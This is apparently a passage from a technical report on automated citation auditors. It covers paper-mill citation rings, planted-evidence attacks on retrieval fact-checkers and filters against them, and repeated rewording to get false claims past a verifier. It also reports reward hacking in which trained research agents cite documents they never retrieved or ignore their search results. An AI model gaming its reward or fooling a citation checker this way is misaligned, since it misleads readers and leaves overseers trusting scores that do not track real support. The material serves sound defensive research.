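According to a Chinese news report, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍* (许, 2026), Adrian Barnett and co-workers found a similar problem in leading cancer journals. They used a language model to screen 33,159 papers from 20 journals and flagged 4,085 (12.3%) as resembling paper-mill products. The flagged papers were cited up to twice as often as the rest and tended to cite one another. Some of them may be genuine, because the model is known to produce false positives. But if the pattern is real, a paper-mill product can get a high influence score from both its journal and its citations.

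Someone can inflate those citation counts with references that readers never see. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) describes "sneaked references", which appear in a paper's metadata but not in its text. One researcher gained 1,564 citations this way. BibAgent requires a mention in the text, so it would not accept the papers containing these references as witnesses, but the extra citations could still raise the influence of a paper that does qualify.

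Honest authors also cite paper-mill papers, which makes those papers look more influential. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers from one suspected mill, many of which had been cited in patents, guidelines and policy documents. The most carefully prepared literature may be less exposed. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (2026) found that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 directly cited a retracted paper-mill article.

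All of these schemes appear intended to raise citation counts. None of these sources reports that anyone planted a false description of a paper to mislead a citation auditor. Doing that would require control over the wording of the citing sentence as well as the choice of paper cited, but a business that already writes papers around paid citations could probably supply both. Researchers who found one network of fake articles told Retraction Watch, in *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, that such schemes could also be used to discredit a colleague.

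### Planted evidence and filters against it

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured how much damage planted evidence can do. They had a language model write five misleading but fluent sentences about each training claim in two datasets. They then added the sentences to the evidence collections, where the planted text made up 3.1% of one and 7.4% of the other. Because the sentences closely matched the claims, they filled up to 35.2% of the places in the search results.

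The effect on the verifier depended on the task. Its F1 score fell from about 0.27 to 0.14, averaged over five runs, on a dataset with six degrees of truth, but only from about 0.57 to 0.53 on one with three labels.

Qazi and colleagues' defense, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences and discards the ten most suspicious. Half of a sentence's suspicion score reflects how little its embedding resembles those of the other 19. For the other half, GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by the words they use, treats the largest cluster as genuine, and penalizes sentences that are far from it or belong to small clusters.

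GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences and raised the F1 score on the six-label dataset to 0.24. Discarding ten of the 20 at random would remove about half of the planted sentences, so GLAD beat chance by only about 20 to 36 percentage points. Of two earlier defenses, TrustRAG removed 54% to 72% and RAGDefender removed 27% to 38%. Applying GLAD to clean evidence did not measurably change accuracy.

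These results apply only loosely to an Evidence Committee. The attacker planted sentences in the evidence used to train the verifier, not in the evidence it read when tested, whereas a committee would read planted papers during the check itself. The attacker also knew nothing about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about it could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

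This kind of filter also depends on most of the evidence being honest. If planted papers outnumber honest ones, as they easily could for an obscure source, the honest papers become the outliers. The filter could also remove the one paper whose author had read the source and corrected a common mistake.

### Checking a claim against a summary

Each cluster's statement is a summary of restated sentences from other papers, so an error can enter at several points between the source and the verdict. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) compared checking claims against summaries with checking them against the original text. A language model answered 944 questions using summaries of retrieved passages and cited those summaries. An NLI model judged 17% of the claims unsupported when it checked them against the summaries, but 88% when it checked them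 against passages traced back to the original text. For questions about research papers, the figures were 50% and 95%.

Mody calls this "attribution laundering", because agreement with the summary is mistaken for support from the source. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the tracing step found a matching passage for only about 41% of the summary text in the first dataset, and any claim without one counted as unsupported. The same NLI model also chose the passages and judged the claims, and no person checked its output, but a second model produced a similar gap on a smaller sample.

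The gap disappeared when the system shortened the text by selecting original sentences and keeping a link to each, with an unsupported rate of 46% by either check. An auditor can apply this by comparing the claim with both the cluster's statement and the witnesses' own sentences. This would show whether the summarizing had removed a limit, but not whether the witnesses had described the source correctly.

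### Reducing the danger

Obtaining the source is the best remedy, because it removes the need for a committee. A journal can use a library subscription or ask the author for the passage behind the claim. Someone should compare an author's copy with the publisher's version, since a deceptive author could alter it. Open copies found online need similar care, because an altered copy could report different results and still match the source on every detail that BibAgent compares.

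If the full text is unavailable, the abstract is the next best evidence. BibAgent stores it for unreadable sources but does not count it in the vote. An abstract can directly show that a citation gives the wrong number or population, and planted papers can't change it. A claim's absence from the abstract proves little, because an abstract of the walking trial might not mention blood pressure.

The source's own references are also hard to manipulate after publication. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, follow citations from the cited paper to the papers it cites. Adding this step raised one language model's F1 score from 0.81 to 0.83 on a test of only 50 citations, and from 0.77 to 0.79 on a test of 712. Following these references can help when the claim repeats an older finding, but older papers don't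 contain the results of a new trial.

When the auditor does need a committee, it can count linked papers as one. In the example with six planted papers, counting all six as one paper with an influence of 0.4 would return the score to −0.76. The auditor wouldn't have to find every link. If it linked any three of the six, four votes would remain and the score would be just below −0.30, although the confidence rule might still make the auditor abstain.

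Looking for shared authors may not be enough. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that the co-authors of paper-mill products tend to form unusually loose networks, because the mill sells places on a paper to people who have never worked together. Discounting papers that share authors could therefore miss a mill and penalize a small field in which everyone has collaborated. Identical reference lists are a more specific signal, though a mill that knew about the test could vary them. Another possible sign is a paper with many citations but few readers, which Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports for the suspect cancer papers.

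Tracing copied wording helps an auditor deal with both honest repetition and coordination. If five papers describe a source in nearly the same words as an earlier paper, the auditor can count only the earliest. Language models can disguise copied wording, but a shared mistake is harder to explain without copying. If six papers all give 42 minutes for a trial that found 24, at least some almost certainly took the figure from another paper instead of the trial. The auditor can't recognize the mistake without the source, but it can notice that the citing papers split into groups with different figures and send the case to a person.

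Nobody appears to have tested any of these discounts on an Evidence Committee. Until someone does, an operator could let the committee raise doubts about a citation but not clear one. The operator would then reword a "supported" verdict as "consistent with how other papers describe this source; source not read" and keep the citation on the list for checking. Citations judged "undecidable" should stay on that list too, because two planted papers or a poorly cited source may be enough to produce that verdict.

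## Limiting access to the auditor and checking its verdicts by hand

Once people know an auditor screens their work, some will try different wordings until one passes. An operator can make this harder by limiting what outsiders can test and by having people check some of the citations the auditor accepts.

### Why repeated attempts work

If each rewording of a false claim has a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The table gives the same calculation for a stronger and a weaker auditor.

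| Chance that one attempt passes | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 99% |

Real attempts may be far from independent. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic score for AI agents that search for documents and cite them. They replaced a citation with a real document that the agent had never retrieved, and counted a success if the score did not fall. A single replacement succeeded in 4.4% of cases and the best of 16 in 13.7%. If the 16 attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 51% of cases. In Leite and colleagues' attacks on fact-checkers, by contrast, 15 rewrites did about as well as 15 independent attempts would have. An operator therefore has to measure how success grows with the number of attempts, because it can't be calculated from the rate for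 one attempt alone.

An open pre-submission checker, such as the "citation firewall" that Li and colleagues propose, lets anyone make these attempts. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, also proposes that students run an auditor on their own drafts. The tool checked a doctoral thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes. In 24 published papers, it wrongly flagged fewer than 5 of 1,212 references. It also failed to verify about 100, but the paper lists only 19 to 30 specific problems, so the low false-flag rate seems to leave out most of the references it could not verify. The tool reads abstracts at most, so it would miss most of the subtle miscitations that a deceiver might test on it.

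Paper mills could make better use of an open checker than a single author could. The 2,062 conference papers that Pirelli matched to advertised titles had more than 7,500 authors in 56 countries. A business with that many customers could spread its queries over many accounts and reuse any type of wording that worked. Nobody has reported a mill doing this.

### A competition entry that consulted the judge

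A team from the University of Technology Sydney has legitimately shown how useful access to a verifier is. One task in the CheckThat! 2026 fact-checking competition asked programs to use a set of web pages to write an article about a claim, and to cite those pages. Part of the score came from Llama-3.2:1B, a small public model, which judged whether each page supported the sentence that cited it.

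The program described in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) first copied one sentence from each page, usually the first that was not boilerplate. It then checked that sentence using the same model and question as the judge. If the answer was no, it tried the next sentence, and if every answer was no, it kept its original choice. This replaced at least one sentence in 60% of the 3,372 validation items and raised citation precision and recall by 0.031.

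The team did this openly in a competition and published its method. The program chose among real quotations from the cited pages.

Consulting the judge worked better than guessing which sentences it would rate highly. Picking the sentence most relevant to the claim, or preferring longer sentences, did worse than taking the first one. Wording that added no evidence also affected the judge's verdicts. Precision and recall rose by 0.035 when the program introduced each quotation by naming its source website.

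The size of the effect on individual items is unclear. Galat and Rizoiu write that scores on the items with swapped sentences rose from near zero to near one, but this would have raised the average by far more than 0.031. Despite access to the judge, the entry came second of 11, with a citation score of 0.299 against the winner's 0.671. The winner cited only 56% of the available pages, and Galat and Rizoiu suspect it left out citations the judge would have rejected, though they did not test this.

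### Verifiers as training rewards

Developers also use verifiers to train models that write cited text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a citation verifier does the scoring, training can have the same effect as an attacker's repeated rewording, even though nobody intends to deceive. An author who used the trained model could then unknowingly submit miscitations that pass the verifier.

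What the model can gain depends on the details of the reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model trained to write research reports. A language model judges each claim against the passages cited for it, and one part of the reward gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge of citation precision in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a passage if it supports "some key points" of the statement. By that standard, the walking trial would count as support for the false link between longer sleep and lower blood pressure, because the trial did find both. A model rewarded only in this way would have no reason to avoid claiming the link.

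Training with an imperfect judge can still improve a model. Leung and colleagues warn that training would reinforce whatever a judge wrongly accepts, and they cite work by Mahmoud and co-workers in which gains under weak judges did not carry over to stronger ones. But they also cite earlier research by Burns and co-workers in which a weaker model's feedback improved a stronger model.

There is some evidence that models learn to look well sourced without using their sources. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied research agents rewarded for correct answers and correctly formatted searches. Some agents came to rely on one search tool whatever the question. Some also ignored what they found, so meaningful changes to the search results did not change their reasoning or answers. The paper's remedy includes a reward that weakens a passage the model has cited and checks whether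 the model then rates the passage as less useful.

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to improve citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) measured how often models cited a source they had not used to write the sentence. Across eight comparisons, the rates for two agents trained by reinforcement learning differed from those of their original models by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents' rewards did not depend on their citations, so this result does not show what happens when a model trains against a citation verifier.

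*HERALD* comes closer, because its reward did include citations. It found that the agent could exploit the reward by citing a real document it had never retrieved. With a heavier penalty for doing so, none of the attacks on 593 questions succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below 0.5%. Adding several more penalties raised the rate to 3.4%, because swapping a citation could remove one of the other penalties. Operators who add checks to an auditor should therefore retest the whole scoring rule.

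The models seldom used this loophole in training. When Liu, Cui and colleagues trained a model with the heavier penalty, only 18 of 58,368 training attempts triggered it. Citation precision was 2 percentage points higher than with the original reward, but the model was no less likely to cite documents it had not retrieved. So a weakness that an attacker can find by searching may have little effect on an ordinary training run, at least one of this length.

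None of these experiments trained a model against a verifier that scores how well citations support claims, then had people check whether the support improved as much as the score. Until someone runs that experiment, developers can at least use different verifiers for training and auditing, and have people check a sample of citations during training. If the verifier's scores rise and the human scores do not, the model is probably learning to raise its score without improving its citations.

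### The study of fake citations and post-training

Naboulsi asked whether training might explain why models invent references. The study was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and analysis plan made public before any model answered a question. It used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third had a well-known source, a third had an obscure but real source, and a third had no correct source.

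Twelve open models answered each question under four prompts. They came from three families, each with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three later versions that had further training in answering people. The models produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations.

Asking the further-trained models for citations raised the share of their answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, so the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised fabrication much less, so length does not explain most of the effect. After Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was 41.5 points. One of the three was a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall in the original base models may not hold for others.

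The study does not prove that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for obscure but real sources, but it did not. The experiment also did not vary the reward, and the models may have been following the instruction to give citations. Most of the increase appeared after the first stage of further training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and normally involves no reward. Base models also cited very little, which kept their fabrication rates low.

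A separate test showed that a carelessly designed reward would favor the models that fabricated more. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without data on which ones were real. It scored the answers of further-trained models higher 86% of the time. When the two answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance. The program was rewarding the number of citations, and it is easy to design a reward that makes the same mistake.

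Simple automatic verification would also have made a poor reward. A program that looked up citations in scholarly databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample of 50, partly because it could not tell nonexistent works from works missing from its databases. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%, but a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the full system's weighted accuracy was 72%, against 55% for always answering "real". Naboulsi labeled both samples alone, and the results concern whether works exist, so they provide little evidence about judging whether a work supports the claim it is cited for.

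### Query limits and hidden scores

Limiting queries gives an author fewer attempts to deceive the auditor. If an author can check each claim only twice, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes about 10% overall. Two checks are enough for an honest author to find a mistake and confirm the correction, and a person can review any claim that still fails. The limit has to cover all versions of a claim about the same source, or each rewording would count as a new claim.

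An attacker who opens ten accounts with two checks each is back to twenty attempts and a 64% chance of success. The operator can tie checks to a registered manuscript or an institutional login, but this makes the tool harder to use for independent researchers and students, who may need it most.

Query limits also fail if the verifier is public. CheckThat! gave teams no feedback on individual submissions, but the Sydney team could run the judge on its own computer as often as it liked. Attackers can also run the NLI model that makes BibAgent's early decisions, and retraining it privately would not stop them from practicing on the public version.

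Hiding the support score makes each attempt less informative. An attacker who sees a score rise from 0.60 to 0.75 knows which change helped, even though both versions failed. With only a verdict, both attempts look the same. The operator can also return verdicts in daily batches to slow the attacker's search. Honest authors need an explanation more than a score, so the checker could show them the passage that seems to conflict with their claim, though this would also give an attacker some guidance.

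Secrets can leak. During the review process for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, someone exploited a weakness in the submission software and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. The organizers then began hearing of collusion attempts, threats and harassment (ICLR, 2026). A hidden test can also be less secret than intended. The secret part of *HALLMARK* contains 244 false references, but Kim and colleagues disclose that 109 of them are altered versions of papers listed as genuine in the public part. Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder, but the auditor should still work tolerably well without it.

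### A second verifier that authors cannot test

A journal can offer one verifier for checking drafts and use a different one after submission. Suppose an attacker who makes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of getting a wording past the first verifier. Ou and colleagues' rewrites kept between half and six-sevenths of their success against another system. If the attacker's rewrites do the same, the chance of passing both verifiers is between 32% and 55%. The attacker gets only one attempt at the second verifier per submission, although a rejected author can try another journal that uses the same one.

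The main drawback is that honest authors may pass the first check and fail the second. If the second verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound citations, independently of one another, a paper with 38 sound citing claims has an 86% chance of at least one false flag. Even at 1%, the chance is 32%. A person must therefore review these flags before the journal contacts anyone, and the public checker should display a notice that passing it does not guarantee acceptance.

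Authors learn more about the secret second verifier each time they see one of its verdicts. The operator can replace it periodically, but must then set new thresholds and run new tests.

### Random checks of accepted citations

An attacker cannot avoid a random check of accepted citations by improving the wording, as long as the journal draws the sample after submission.

Suppose people check 5% of accepted citations and catch 80% of the bad ones they see. Each deceptive citation then has a 4% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one of ten is 1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or 34%.

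| Share of accepted citations checked | At least one of ten caught, if reviewers catch 50% | At least one of ten caught, if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 34% |
| 10% | 40% | 57% |
| 25% | 74% | 89% |

For the same amount of work, spreading checks over many papers is better than checking a few papers completely. If an author puts ten deceptive citations in one paper and the journal fully checks 5% of papers, it catches the author only about 5% of the time. If it checks 5% of the citations in every paper, it finds at least one of the ten 34% of the time and can then check the rest of that paper.

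This second step would also affect honest authors. At the error rates found in medicine, a 5% sample would reveal at least one faulty citation in about 26% of papers with 45 citing claims. If only serious errors led to a full check, the figure would be about 14%. Both figures would be lower in practice because the auditor would already have flagged some errors. A full check should therefore be a routine correction service, not an investigation of the author.

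Human checks also reveal whether the auditor has changed. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the share of citations that the language model judged fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. At about the same time, the model's searches became less thorough. They later recovered, but the share judged fabricated stayed high, and Naboulsi could not establish why. An operator can detect such a shift by regularly rerunning the auditor on a fixed set of hand-labeled citations.

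### How accurately people check citations

The 80% catch rate in these calculations is an assumption. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often a person checking a claim against its source notices that the source does not support it, and none for claims written to deceive that person.

Peer review can miss invented references when nobody has the specific job of checking them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, cited works that do not exist. These were about 1% of the accepted papers, and three to five experts had reviewed each one. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also examines invented references that passed review at leading conferences. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers and preprints from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented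 references, and that journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

These figures do not measure how well people check citations when they try, because reviewers are mainly judging the research, and NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions that year. Checking that a cited work exists is easier than judging whether it supports a claim, so people who missed invented works would probably have missed subtle miscitations too.

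People agreed 84% to 88% of the time in Verma's legal test, and BibAgent's experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73. Agreement is only a rough guide to how many errors people catch, but these figures suggest that catching 80% of ordinary errors is plausible and that a single reviewer will sometimes be wrong. People are still needed for the hardest cases. Leung and colleagues had a person settle 115 cases in which six models disagreed about whether a citation supported its claim, and the individual models had matched the person's verdict only 43% to 67% of the time.

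A journal can measure how often its reviewers catch miscitations by mixing known ones into their work. With 50 known miscitations, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The reviewers should read the source before the auditor's explanation, much as Naboulsi labeled the harder sample without seeing the evidence the system had gathered.

Cited authors could also check citations. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* who wrote to scholars whose work had been falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson, was surprised to be contacted. That case involved an invented reference, but a journal could also ask authors whether a claim represents their paper correctly. They know the paper well, although some will object to fair criticism.

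### What conferences and arXiv do now

The best-documented policies deal with references to works that do not exist. ICLR 2026 checked its submissions automatically, using bibliographic databases and a web search. According to ICLR, the check had a significant false-positive rate, flagging, for example, references to real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, reviewed the flags, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged submission. The conference rejected submissions with confirmed false references without further review, and let authors appeal.

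ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, acted later in the process, when its final checks for 2026 found more than 100 accepted papers citing works that did not exist. Human experts confirmed the automated flags, and the conference withdrew the acceptances, although some authors may already have made travel plans. Its executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

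The preprint server arXiv can impose a harsher penalty, a year's suspension, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors submitted unchecked output from a language model, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Such evidence includes invented references and instructions that the model left in the text. A moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, according to The Next Web, and heise online adds that authors can appeal. Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

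Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a debate over whether conferences should retract papers with invented references, let the authors correct them, or reject such papers at submission. Venues also have not agreed on what counts as an invented reference. Kim and colleagues found that the definition can change which checking tool ranks first, for instance depending on whether it includes a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

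These policies are a poor model for punishing miscitation. A thorough search can usually show that a work does not exist, but whether a source supports a claim is often a matter of judgment. Someone could write that evening walks "lengthen sleep" because they read about the walking trial carelessly or because they meant to deceive. The sentence needs correcting either way, but it would not be incontrovertible evidence of carelessness or deceit.

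### Protecting authors from false accusations

When invented references are rare, even an accurate checker mostly flags innocent authors. If 10 of 1,000 references are invented and a tool catches all of them but wrongly flags 4% of the rest, it produces 10 correct flags and about 40 false ones. Kim and colleagues found that the best model wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine references and the worst flagged 70%. They conclude that people need to review every flag. GPTZero, the company that found the 53 NeurIPS papers, did this before publishing its results, according to Fortune (2026).

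Asking the author first can prevent a mistaken penalty. When the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026 screened submissions for AI-written text, the organizers rejected 178 outright but, for another 123, gave the authors a chance to show how much of the work was theirs (NeurIPS, 2026). Asking first makes even more sense for citations, because an author can point to the passage that supports the claim. Janse van Rensburg likewise recommends that supervisors discuss flagged references with students before reaching any conclusion.

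For a citation flagged as unsupported, a fair procedure could work as follows:

1. A reviewer reads the source and confirms the problem without relying on the auditor's explanation.
2. The journal privately sends the author the claim, the relevant passage and the reason for the concern.
3. The author corrects the claim or identifies the passage that supports it.
4. If they still disagree, someone who took no part in the first decision and knows the field reads the source and decides.
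5. Any question of misconduct goes to a separate process that considers other evidence, such as a pattern across several papers.

Letting authors respond takes time and partly conflicts with secrecy, because they cannot answer a charge without knowing what it is. The journal can resolve most of the conflict by telling the author which passage was flagged and why, while keeping the support score, the threshold and the choice of verifier private. A deceptive author will still learn something from each exchange, but a human reviewer will read the next version.

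Successful appeals also show the operator where the auditor flags citations wrongly. The count of these errors is incomplete because some authors will change a sound sentence rather than argue, and students and junior researchers may be the least willing to object. The operator can correct for this by having someone recheck a random sample of unappealed flags.
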